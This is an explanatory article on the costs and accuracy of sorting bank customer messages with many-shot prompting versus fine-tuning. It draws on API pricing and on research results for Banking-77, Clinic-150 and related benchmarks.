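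Suppose the bank uses GPT-6.2 Astra with 500 demonstrations, which take 13,700 tokens. Reading them from the cache costs $0.0055. A new message of 30 tokens adds $0.0002, and a label of 10 tokens, at the output price of $40 per million tokens, adds $0.0004. The total is about 0.6 cents per message, or about $6,100 per million messages.

With all 10,003 demonstrations in the prompt, each message costs about 22 cents, or $220,000 for a million messages. It would cost about 11 cents if OpenAI didn't charge extra for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, the price doubles for input and cached input and rises by half for output. TrustList lists the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra. The higher prices apply to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens.

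The Banking-77 training set is about 274,000 tokens, just over that threshold. The bank could halve its bill by leaving out 150 of the 10,003 demonstrations. The full set is so close to the threshold that a slightly different tokenizer could put it on either side.

Google has been moving away from such surcharges. It applied them above 128,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 and above 200,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Gemini 4 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google Cloud lists a single price regardless of prompt length.

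The table compares four closed models. The last two columns give the cost of reading the demonstrations from the cache for 1,000 messages, including OpenAI's surcharge where it applies. The prices for GPT-6 Luna come from OpenAI and also double for long prompts.

| Model | Input (US$ per million tokens) | Cached input (US$ per million tokens) | 500 demonstrations, 1,000 messages (US$) | 10,003 demonstrations, 1,000 messages (US$) |
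|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 5.48 | 219.27 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 2.06 | 41.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.50 | 0.15 | 2.06 | 41.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 5.48 |

The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash use its standard price. Google is crediting back half of what customers spend on the model until 31 December 2026.

Reasoning is one of two further charges that can exceed the cost of the cached demonstrations. Providers bill the model's step-by-step reasoning as output, and according to TrustList, customers cannot switch it off on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning before it gives a label, that reasoning costs 0.8 cents, more than the cost of 500 cached demonstrations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends GPT-6 Luna for focused, high-volume tasks, and customers can turn Luna's reasoning off.

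The other charge is for writing to the cache, which OpenAI prices at 1.25 times ordinary input. The stored text expires after 30 minutes (TrustList also lists a 12-hour option at twice the price). For the full Banking-77 set on GPT-6.2 Astra, each write costs $5.48 and each later read $0.22. Without caching, every call would cost $4.39 in input, so caching is cheaper overall from the second call. If messages arrive hours apart, the cache will have expired each time and the bank gains nothing.

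Google instead charges an hourly storage fee for explicit caching, which is $1 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Storing the full set costs $0.27 an hour, or about $200 a month, while reading it once at full price costs $0.41. If fewer than about three messages arrive every four hours, it is cheaper to send all the demonstrations with each message.

Caching also makes it relatively more expensive to choose demonstrations separately for each message, because the start of the prompt then changes every time and can't be reused from the cache. On GPT-6.2 Astra, 25 freshly chosen demonstrations cost as much as 500 cached ones.

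A bank that can wait for its answers can pay half the standard price by using OpenAI's Batch service, which processes requests in bulk.

### When a tuned model becomes cheaper

With a tuned model, the bank pays once for training and then very little for each message. A fair comparison of the two costs requires a model that customers can both prompt and tune, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud lists supervised tuning for it at $10 per million training tokens. The same list has tuning prices for 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite, so by the end of November Google's customers could apparently tune models other than 3.5 Flash.

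Google calculates training tokens by multiplying the number of tokens in the dataset by the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Assuming five epochs for illustration, training on the Banking-77 training set would use 1.37 million tokens and cost $13.70.

Each message costs the same on both routes, apart from the demonstrations, as long as the tuned model runs at the ordinary price. Google charges that price on its global service. Tuning therefore pays for itself once the bank has saved $13.70 on cached demonstrations. The number of messages this takes is

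N = E · (n_train / n_prompt) · (p_train / p_cached)

where E is the number of epochs, n_train the number of examples used for tuning, n_prompt the number of demonstrations in the prompt, and p_train and p_cached the prices of a training token and a cached token. The length of a demonstration cancels out, so the formula gives the same answer for short messages and for long documents.

If the bank puts all 10,003 examples in the prompt, N is 5 × 1 × (10 / 0.15), or about 333 messages. N rises to about 6,700 with 500 examples and about 67,000 with 50. Google's credits for December would double these figures if they did not also apply to tuning. Storage fees would lower the figures.

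Tuning Gemini 3.8 Flash and running it on the bank's million messages would cost about $134. Prompting the same model would cost about $2,200 with 500 demonstrations and $41,000 with the whole training set. On price alone, prompting with the whole set makes sense only for small jobs.

Two things weaken the case for tuning. The $2,200 may well be less than the cost of the staff time needed to prepare a tuning job, test the result and repeat the work when Google retires the base model. The bank can also put many new messages into one call. With 50 messages per call, the cost of the demonstrations is split 50 ways, which raises the break-even point from 333 messages to about 17,000, although the model may be less accurate when it has to give 50 answers at once.

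The choice of model affects the cost even more. GPT-6 Luna, with 500 cached demonstrations and no reasoning, would sort a million messages for about $145, close to the $134 for the tuned Gemini. Tuning would then pay for itself only after about 550,000 messages. With 400 demonstrations or fewer, Luna would be slightly cheaper on every message, so tuning would never pay for itself. These figures don't account for differences in accuracy between the two models, and a small open model that the bank tunes and runs itself would have different costs.

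### Waiting times and rate limits

Long prompts also slow the model down. Caching avoids reprocessing the demonstrations, but the model must still use everything stored to produce each new token, which Bertsch and colleagues describe as compute-intensive. They therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when efficiency matters most. They add that running a separate tuned model for each task may cost more than running one general model with different prompts.

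The delay should be small for a classifier that outputs only a label, because the model generates just a few tokens. It grows when the model reasons at length first, and is longest when the cache has expired, because the model must then process all 274,000 tokens before it starts to answer.

Customers can pay for faster responses. OpenAI charges twice the standard price for its Fast mode, and Anthropic also charges double for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that it says is up to 2.5 times as fast.

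Rate limits can rule out long prompts even for a customer willing to pay for them. Providers cap the tokens a customer can send per minute, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's cap is 1 million on the lowest paid tier and 40 million on the highest. If cached tokens count in full towards the cap, a customer on the lowest paid tier can sort three messages a minute with the whole Banking-77 set in the prompt, and a million messages would take about six months, compared with almost five days on the highest tier. With 500 demonstrations, a million messages would take nine or ten days on the lowest paid tier and under six hours on the highest.

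OpenAI also limits how many tokens a customer can have waiting in its Batch service. For GPT-6 Astra, the lowest paid tier allows 1.5 million, according to OpenAI, enough for five prompts with the full set. The highest tier allows 15 billion, or about 55,000 such prompts.

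## How well models use hundreds or thousands of examples

By 2026, a bank could fit all its labelled examples into one prompt. But the model might choose the same label without some of them, in which case the bank is paying for tokens that don't affect the answer. Researchers test for this by removing examples, changing their labels or moving them around the prompt, then measuring how much accuracy changes.

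### Prompts with many classes

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on six classification tasks with 28 to 174 classes. Each prompt contained up to five rounds of examples, with one example of every class in each round, so prompts ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens depending on the task. Each model then classified 500 new inputs per task, spread evenly over the classes.

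Besides Banking-77, the tasks include GoEmotions, in which the model names the emotion in a Reddit comment, and Few-NERD, in which it sorts the names in a paragraph into 66 types. In TacRED and DialogRE, the model identifies how two people or things are related, in news text and in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. In Discovery, it chooses which of 174 linking expressions (words like "however") connects two sentences. The table gives the scores of four closed models on four of the tasks, with one round and with five. The scores are accuracy for Banking-77 and Discovery, and F1 for the other two.

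| Task | Classes | Prompt length (tokens) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 77 | 2,000–11,000 | 73.5 → 84.4 | 80.8 → 71.4 | 60.0 → 26.0 | 28.8 → 70.4 |
| TacRED | 41 | 4,000–18,000 | 74.4 → 84.2 | 71.1 → 72.3 | 68.7 → 44.3 | 72.6 → 82.3 |
| DialogRE | 36 | 8,000–32,000 | 42.9 → 57.7 | 40.6 → 45.3 | 16.8 → 0 | 29.6 → 34.3 |
| Discovery | 174 | 10,000–50,000 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 2.8 → 0.4 | 1.2 → 0.2 | 14.0 → 2.8 |

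Every model failed on Discovery, a task with 174 classes. Random guessing would score about 0.6%, and by the fifth round three of the four closed models scored below that. A fine-tuned BERT reaches 87%, so the task is learnable.

On the other three tasks, GPT-4 Turbo improved with every round, while Claude 3 Opus collapsed after the second or third. Several small open models scored exactly 0 on Banking-77 at every length. Random guessing would give 1.3%, so these models were probably writing answers that were not on the list of labels.

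Bertsch and colleagues replied in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that the failing tasks already behaved oddly in short prompts. With their models, accuracy on TacRED fell between 1 and 10 demonstrations. Accuracy on Discovery was close to zero at every length and fell between 5 and 10 demonstrations. Because the models already failed with ten demonstrations, long prompts were not the cause. They left such tasks out of their study and pointed out that both groups saw accuracy on Banking-77 improve with more demonstrations.

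The reply explains only part of the result. Ten demonstrations can show at most ten of Discovery's 174 classes, so a poor score with ten is unsurprising, but that does not explain why five full rounds did no better. The strongest closed models had no trouble with TacRED. On Banking-77, the improvement was far from general. GPT-4o lost 9 points between the first and fifth rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 12 between the third and fifth, and Claude 3 Opus lost 37 between the second and fifth. These prompts took up less than a tenth of each model's context window, so a full window cannot be the reason for the drops.

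### Later models

Bertsch and colleagues also gave between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150 to two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) and Llama 3.1 405B (open). Accuracy kept rising beyond the few-shot range but soon levelled off, and they suggest that returns may already be diminishing at 1,000 demonstrations. Part of the gain came from the models giving fewer invalid labels, which a plain list of the valid labels might have achieved in far fewer tokens.

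Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) ran a broader test in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, giving 12 models prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and averaging the scores over five tasks, including Banking-77 and Clinic-150. Every model improved up to 16,000 tokens, but their results diverged after that. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 36.4 to 74.2 at 32,000 tokens, then slipped to 72.4 at 128,000. Llama 3.1 70B reached 78.5 at 64,000 tokens, then dropped to 65.6 at 128,000. GLM-4 9B, a much smaller open model, was still improving at 128,000 tokens.

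Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1 was trained too little on such long texts, because the long examples in one stage of its training averaged about 38,000 tokens. If so, the drop depends more on the model's training than on the number of demonstrations, and models built for a million tokens may decline later or not at all. Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant drop on their tasks, but their prompts stopped at about 80,000 tokens, and their open models could produce only valid labels, so they could not fail by producing invalid ones.

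The evidence from 2026 comes from other tasks, and much of it involves far fewer demonstrations. *QCalEval* (2026) measures how well 17 models sort quantum-computer calibration plots, with up to five labelled examples of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 44.4 with no examples to 84.7 with five. All five sizes of Qwen3.5 tested did best with one example and got worse with more, and the largest declined more steeply. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit advertising, yes-or-no decisions improved little after 16 to 32 demonstrations. Decisions among several classes kept improving up to 128 demonstrations in the best models, which is useful for an organisation with many classes.

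Long prompts can still reduce accuracy sharply. On reasoning tasks, *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when demonstrations retrieved from the training set replaced random ones and made the prompt longer. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, so that the prompt returned to its original length, restored accuracy. Those demonstrations are worked problems, some of which include failed attempts, so they contain much more to distract a model than a one-line bank message does.

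Irrelevant material can also hurt classification. Xu et al. (2024), in *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, put demonstrations of many tasks in one prompt and tested models on each task. GPT-4o failed 15% of the cases on average, and open models did much worse. A bank that sorts messages, loan files and complaints may do better with a separate prompt for each task than with one prompt containing all its demonstrations.

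*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the strongest models need long prompts. In its tests on long documents and long programming jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy when they worked with short contexts and read what they needed from files. None of the tasks is plain classification like the bank's, where the useful part of the prompt changes with every message.

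### Recognising a task or learning one

A model can use demonstrations in a prompt to label an input correctly in two ways. In task recognition, the demonstrations activate something the model learned in training. In task learning, the model learns the relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations themselves. Pan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023 and, according to Bertsch and colleagues, suggested that task learning continues to benefit from more examples.

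A model can't have learned a task with invented words from its training text, so it has to work out the rule from the examples in the prompt. In one prompt from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the demonstrations label "kludom trolom blidom" as quil and "tratak grodak gridak" as zorp. After a dozen lines, a careful reader sees that words ending in -om go with quil and words ending in -ak go with zorp.

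*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong labels in the demonstrations lower performance, which suggests that models do more than recognise the task. Some early experiments had suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. The study gave three older open models 16 demonstrations and replaced some or all of the labels with wrong ones. With every label wrong, average macro-F1 over six tasks fell by 8.5 points for GPT-2 Large, the smallest model, and by 17.9 for GPT-J, the largest, so the larger model relied more on the labels it was shown.

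### Looking up an example or learning a rule

Task learning could work in two ways. The model might find the demonstrations most like the new message and copy their label. For example, if the prompt contains "I am still waiting on my card?" with the label card_arrival, the model would give "Still waiting for my new card" the same label. Or the model might combine many demonstrations into a rule, such as classifying questions about how long delivery takes as card_delivery_estimate and messages about a late card as card_arrival.

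It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a model is applying a rule or matching similar examples. In the invented-word task, none of the three words in the final line, "grinom blorom skedom", appears in the demonstrations. A model could answer quil by applying the rule about endings, or by finding that the line looks most like the other lines with -om words.

Zou and colleagues tried to separate them by removing demonstrations. For each test input, they made one prompt without the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it and another without the 10% least similar. They call the ratio of the two scores, averaged over seven prompt lengths l from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, the sample learning ratio:

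SLR = (1/7) · Σ_l (score without the least similar / score without the most similar)

The ratio is near 1 when the similar demonstrations matter no more than the others, and well above 1 when the model depends on them. Banking-77, Clinic-150 and fine-grained TREC had high ratios, while mathematics problems and summarisation stayed close to 1.

Removing the most similar demonstrations might also remove the right label. To check this, Zou and colleagues replaced them with very different demonstrations that had the same labels, and the pattern held. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, they also tried keeping only the most similar 10%. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2-72B scored almost the same as with the full set, and the scores converged at 64,000 tokens. At that length, about 90% of the demonstrations therefore added almost nothing to any particular answer, although the 10% that mattered differed for each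 message.

This is strong evidence that the model looks up similar examples, but it could still be learning a rule. The messages most similar to a new one also show where the boundary between labels lies near it, so a model that learned a rule would also do worse without them.

### Demonstrations in blocks

Bertsch and colleagues studied the same problem by examining attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one, giving some more weight than others. Ordinarily, the thousandth example in a prompt can draw on all 999 before it. If the model builds a rule by comparing examples as it processes them, these connections between distant examples should matter a great deal.

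One study cut most of the attention links between demonstrations. Using a version of Llama-2-7B with a 32,000-token window, it divided a fixed set of Banking-77 demonstrations into equal-sized blocks. Each demonstration could attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it, and the first block in the prompt. The first block was included because models tend to rest some of their attention on the opening of a text, and the method fails if they cannot. The new message could still attend to every demonstration.

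With fewer than 10 demonstrations per block, accuracy was close to zero. With blocks of 50, it reached 95% of what the model achieved with ordinary attention. The researchers then added more blocks of the same size. When blocks held more than about 10 demonstrations, each added block raised accuracy sharply, even though no single demonstration could draw on more of the others. They conclude that many-shot prompts help mainly by giving the model more examples in which to find a match.

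Blocks of 50 still allow plenty of comparison between neighbouring intents, because a demonstration at the end of its block can draw on up to 199 others, more than two per intent. The 95% is relative to the accuracy of ordinary attention. This model's best score on Banking-77 with randomly chosen demonstrations is 82.4%. If ordinary attention did about as well here, the blocked version would reach 78%, a nontrivial loss of 4 points.

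The argument also has a gap, because the model could still combine the demonstrations into something like a rule when it processes the new message, which draws on all of them at once through many layers. The experiment shows only that demonstrations do not need to be compared with distant ones in advance.

### Language models against simple classifiers

Lookup and rule learning have simple counterparts in statistics. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new text the most common label among the labelled examples most similar to it. Logistic regression learns a basic rule by fitting a weight to each feature of the text and using the weighted sum to separate the classes. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave language models and both classifiers the same examples, chosen for their similarity to each test input, and compared the answers.

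The experiments used three language models, six public datasets and 1 to 30 examples. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with 10 examples. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two classifiers agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour (%) | Logistic regression (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Agreement of GPT-4o-mini with nearest neighbour (kappa) |
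|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 88 | 88 | 89 | 0.87 |
| News Category (news topics) | 82 | 83 | 87 | 0.67 |
| AuTexTification (machine-written text) | 59 | 58 | 58 | 0.09 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive content) | 78 | 78 | 78 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 72 | 73 | 92 | 0.44 |
| SemEval-2019 (offensive content) | 46 | 56 | 70 | 0.30 |

On AG News, the language model behaves almost exactly like a vote among ten neighbours. On SST-2, it scores 92%, 20 points better than the vote, and does just as well with a single example, so it is clearly relying on what it already knows about sentiment. On AuTexTification, the two methods have nearly identical scores, but the kappa of 0.09 means they are often right about different texts, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that they work the same way.

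Human annotators judged how relevant the chosen examples were to the texts. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that the language model's predictions agreed more with those of nearest neighbour on the datasets where relevance was high. Where it was low, the model seemed to rely on its training instead. The correlation between relevance and agreement was 0.73 with 10 examples, but it is based on six datasets, and they acknowledge that it does not establish a cause. Overall, the language models' predictions agreed slightly more with nearest neighbour than with logistic regression, partly because every prompt contained only the nearest neighbours.

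Where relevant examples exist, a nearest-neighbour classifier can replace the language model. A bank can run the classifier on its own machines without sending customers' messages anywhere, and can test it for almost nothing on a few hundred held-out messages. If it scores within a point or two of the closed model, the closed model isn't adding much.

### Labels that only the demonstrations explain

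An outsider could interpret the labels in all of those datasets. *Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang et al., 2026) used harder versions of Banking-77, Clinic-150 and three similar tasks. It replaced the class names with numbers, so that 12 might stand for card_arrival, and a model could learn what each number meant only from the demonstrations, which filled prompts of 128,000 tokens.

The study tested sparse attention, which saves memory by keeping a model's stored processing of some tokens and discarding the rest. It tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on prompts with many demonstrations. With ordinary attention, the tuned model reached 91.4% on Banking-77 and 97.4% on Clinic-150. It still scored about 92% on Banking-77 when it kept only the start of the prompt and roughly the last quarter, so about three-quarters of the demonstrations made no measurable difference to the score.

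The 91.4% result shows that a small model can use thousands of demonstrations with meaningless labels once someone has trained it to, but not that models can do this without training. The untuned model scored between 17% and 57% with sparse attention, depending on what it discarded. A customer of a closed model that cannot be tuned also has to work without tuning, though with a far stronger model. The result also depends on the numbering, because if 12 meant card_arrival in every prompt, the model could have learned that during tuning and would no longer have needed the demonstrations.

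### Order and position

When a prompt has few demonstrations, their order can change the model's answer. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations and measured the share of predictions that changed. On all five of their classification datasets, that share was less than half as large with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. A bank that caches one prompt for a million messages therefore risks less from its choice of order if the prompt has many demonstrations.

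Sorting the demonstrations by label, however, can lower scores sharply. Organisations can easily do this by accident, because database exports often arrive sorted. Sorting hardly matters with few examples per class, since there is little to group, but with 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150 it lowered the 32,000-token Llama-2 model's score by 25.7 points. Stronger models were also affected. When Li and colleagues grouped 123 TacRED demonstrations by class, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 20.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 22.3.

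Pure lookup cannot explain why sorting examples by label hurts performance, because a sorted prompt contains the same examples as a shuffled one. Bertsch and colleagues infer that a demonstration becomes useful partly through its contrast with nearby demonstrations that have other labels, which is consistent with the failure of very small blocks. The models are therefore better described as comparing examples with their neighbours first, then doing lookup among them. Shuffling a sorted list is easy and avoids the loss.

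More recent work shows that the position of a piece of text still affects how models use it, although the favoured position varies. *Mixing Matters* (2026) reports that models answering questions from ten documents all did better when the evidence was at the end, while the effect of placing it at the beginning depended on the model family. The study covers a small set of models and describes its ten-document results as exploratory. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models chose promising materials from a long list. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries, while Gemma 4 31B's picks were spread more widely. The bias toward early entries was much weaker when the models saw the list in small batches.

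Those studies concern documents and lists. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) is closer to the bank's problem. It shows that one corrupted demonstration does more or less damage depending on its position among the others, even though the position carries no information. A single mislabelled message could therefore matter more in one position than in another.

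Demonstrations can also bias a model's answers. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models favour a particular option letter in multiple-choice questions, though larger models do so less. Adding five worked examples made the bias worse in several models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly spread. It is less clear whether an uneven mix of classes biases a classifier in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that it made little difference with 16 demonstrations, but they used small, old models.

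### What to expect with private labels

Public benchmarks probably overstate how much recognition helps on private data. Banking-77 has been online since 2020, so a model may have seen its messages, or at least its label names, during training, but it cannot have seen a bank's own files. If a private scheme uses internal codes such as C-17 and C-18, the model also gets no help from label names, and the task resembles the one with numbered labels. An organisation that uses such codes should give its classes descriptive names before it tries anything more expensive.

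Suppose the bank's staff file a message about a missing card under card_delivery_estimate if fewer than ten working days have passed, and under card_arrival otherwise. (This rule is invented.) A customer writes that she has waited six working days and is getting worried.

A model that only recognises the task relies on the label names, so it wrongly answers card_arrival for the customer who is waiting for a card. On this account, accuracy rises quickly over the first few dozen demonstrations, as the model picks up the labels and the format, and then levels off. The remaining errors all involve distinctions that the bank invented, so more examples would not fix them.

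If the model looks up similar messages, its answer depends on which demonstrations are in the prompt. It will probably be right if one comes from another customer who is worried after five or six days, and may be wrong if the closest match is a complaint about a two-week wait. Adding demonstrations then keeps raising accuracy as long as the new ones resemble messages that the earlier ones did not cover. Accuracy should level off early for common intents and keep improving for intents that are rare or that customers phrase in many ways. This predicts the slow gains on tasks with many classes, and it gives the bank a reason to select demonstrations for each message.

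If the model learns rules, a few demonstrations close to the ten-day cutoff could help more than hundreds of typical ones, and the model would handle wording it has never seen. Stating the rule in a sentence would work even better and cost less than either set of demonstrations.

The evidence for intent classification favours lookup, with some recognition mixed in. Most of it comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, however, and the strongest models of 2026 may well be better at inferring a rule such as the ten-day line. A bank can check this on its own data by repeating the removal test on a few hundred held-out messages, classifying each one without the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it and again, as a control, without a random 10%. If accuracy drops much further without the similar demonstrations, the model is relying on close matches and the bank should work on coverage.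 If accuracy is about the same in both runs, most of the demonstrations are probably dispensable and written definitions are a better use of effort.

Label errors also do more harm when a model copies labels from similar demonstrations, because one wrong label can spread to every new message that resembles its demonstration. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels still did less harm in a prompt than in fine-tuning on the same 16 examples. Errors are also easier to fix in a prompt, because staff can correct the demonstration and the next call uses the new label.

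## How the gap changes with the number of examples

A prompted model that mostly looks up similar messages should gain less and less from each added demonstration. A fine-tuned model often does badly with few examples, but it can keep learning from thousands more than fit in the context window. The same-model gap (the tuned model's accuracy minus the prompted model's) should therefore start negative and turn positive as examples are added.

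Most of the evidence fits this pattern, but depending on the study, tuning overtakes prompting at a few dozen examples, at several thousand, or not at all. Two early studies found tuning as good as prompting, or better, with fewer than a hundred examples.

### Early results with 16 to 70 examples

Liu and colleagues (2022) put their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. Parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, train only a small set of numbers. According to Bertsch and colleagues, the 2022 study tuned on 20 to 70 examples with a method called T-Few and generally got better results than with prompting. T-Few includes an extra round of training before the model sees the task. The study also used an encoder-decoder model, which reads the input with one network and writes the answer with another, whereas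 GPT-3 and Llama use a single network for both.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tries to make the comparison fairer by using the same model for both methods. Most earlier studies had prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3, and tuned a far smaller one, such as RoBERTa Large, so they compared different models as well as different methods. Mosbach and colleagues tested seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models, from 125 million weights to 30 billion, the largest their hardware could run. Both methods got 16 examples, and the researchers repeated each test with ten random draws. Prompts could not hold many more examples, because OPT's context window is 2,048 tokens and 32 examples from one dataset did not fit.

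Each task had two classes. In MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. On new examples from the same datasets, prompting and tuning performed about equally, and neither did very well. When prompted, the largest model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE, where random guessing would get 50%. On QQP, only 10 of the 70 tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

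A harder test used sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. Tuning was ahead in the two smaller models but not in the largest. For models adapted on RTE, tuning led in-context learning on the same model by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and 11 points at 13 billion, but trailed by 2 points at 30 billion. For models adapted on MNLI, tuning led by 9 and 8 points at the two smaller sizes, and the gap was 0 at 30 billion.

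Bertsch and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that tuning generally did better on both kinds of test, but the study's own result on ordinary test data was a tie.

### Ten to two thousand demonstrations

Bertsch and colleagues tested many more examples. They prompted Llama-2-7B, and variants of it with longer context windows, with up to about 2,000 randomly chosen demonstrations and averaged the results over ten random draws. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a classification head on increasing amounts of the same data, both by training every weight and with LoRA. Training ran for 30 passes through the data. They chose the LoRA settings by trial on Banking-77 and used them for all five datasets. Each dataset had a test set of 250 messages.

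Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of the variant with an 80,000-token window by 36.8 points on average, and by up to 50.8 points on one dataset. The table shows the best accuracy of the original model and of this variant. The last column gives the smallest number of demonstrations at which the variant reached 95% of its best accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | Llama-2-7B, 4,096-token window (%) | Variant, 80,000-token window (%) | Demonstrations for 95% of the variant's best |
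|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 1,000 |

The original model's window holds only 100 to 162 of these demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues tuned this model, so in a strict same-model comparison on Banking-77, tuning would only have to beat 56.4%. They mostly compared the tuned model with the longer-window variants, which score much higher. A closed model of 2026 has room for thousands of demonstrations, so the comparison with the longer-window variants is more relevant for a bank.

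With few examples, prompting was generally more accurate than LoRA tuning. On most datasets, LoRA never reached the accuracy of long prompts, even when it had more examples. Full tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than a prompt could hold. One exception was Clinic-150, where neither kind of tuning ever beat prompting at the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a classifier with so many classes needs more training data. They show the accuracy of the tuned models only as curves, without exact crossing points, but they report that tuning overtakes prompting on some datasets once it has several thousand examples.

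In nearly all tuning runs, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training examples. The models that did badly with few examples had therefore learned those examples, but what they learned did not carry over to new messages.

The researchers picked the tuned model's best version by its test score, which favours tuning. Prompting was still ahead with few examples, which makes that finding stronger. The finding that full tuning is ahead with many examples is less certain, because some of the lead may come from picking whichever of 30 versions scored highest by chance.

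### Why the studies disagree

The number of classes is probably the main reason for the disagreement. In a two-class task, 16 examples give the model eight of each class. Clinic-150 would need about 1,200 examples for the same coverage, so a test with many more examples than the early ones can still give the model only a few of each class.

The tuned models also differed in how they produced answers. Mosbach and colleagues trained OPT to answer "Yes" or "No", and Liu and colleagues also had their model generate text as usual, so both methods could use what the model had already learned about the answer words. Bertsch and colleagues used a classification head, which has to learn a score for each of up to 151 classes. Although its starting values came from the label names, it still had much more to learn from each example.

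The prompted models in the early studies were also weak, which made tuning look better. OPT, for example, scored only 61.7% on RTE. T-Few may also have helped tuning. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that methods built for small datasets, such as T-Few, might close the gap between LoRA and prompting when examples are few. They left T-Few out because it requires an extra training stage and because its developers had focused on encoder-decoder models.

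### The same models with 30 and with 150 examples

In a later study, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) found that prompting beat full tuning in some tests and lost to it in others. They compared the two methods on three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, using 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which the best models of 2022 did badly. Most tasks have 250 examples, of which the researchers kept 100 for testing and used up to 150 for prompting or tuning.

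They chose the learning rate and the number of passes without setting aside labeled examples for validation. Instead, they had the model predict each new example before training on it, and kept the settings that gave the most correct predictions. For prompting, they tried between 1 and 100 demonstrations and reported the best result.

| Model | Examples | Prompted (%) | Tuned (%) | Same-model gap (points) | Tuned, with demonstrations in the prompt (%) |
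|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | −9.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | −4.3 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | −2.0 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | +13.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | +13.1 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | +8.4 | 81.8 |

At every model size, prompting did better than fine-tuning with 30 examples and much worse with 150. If the gap changes by the same amount each time the number of examples doubles, fine-tuning overtakes prompting at roughly 40 to 60 examples. With LoRA, however, the fine-tuned 9B model was already slightly ahead at 30 examples (59.1%, against 57.1% when prompted), and it reached 70.2% with 150.

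The gap changed sign because the prompted models did not improve with the extra 120 examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger closed model that the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune, rose from 72.8% to 76.6%. The largest Gemma model had the smallest gap at 150 examples, as the largest OPT model did in the earlier study. Both results suggest that the gap shrinks as models get stronger, but neither measures the gap for a closed model of 2026.

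The last column of the table shows results for models that Bornschein and colleagues trained on prompts containing demonstrations and then gave demonstrations again at test time. This beat both prompting alone and ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin. With 150 examples, the 27B model scored 17.6 points higher than with prompting alone, about twice the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and prompting on the same model. Comparing prompting with a tuned model that sees no demonstrations can therefore understate what tuning offers.

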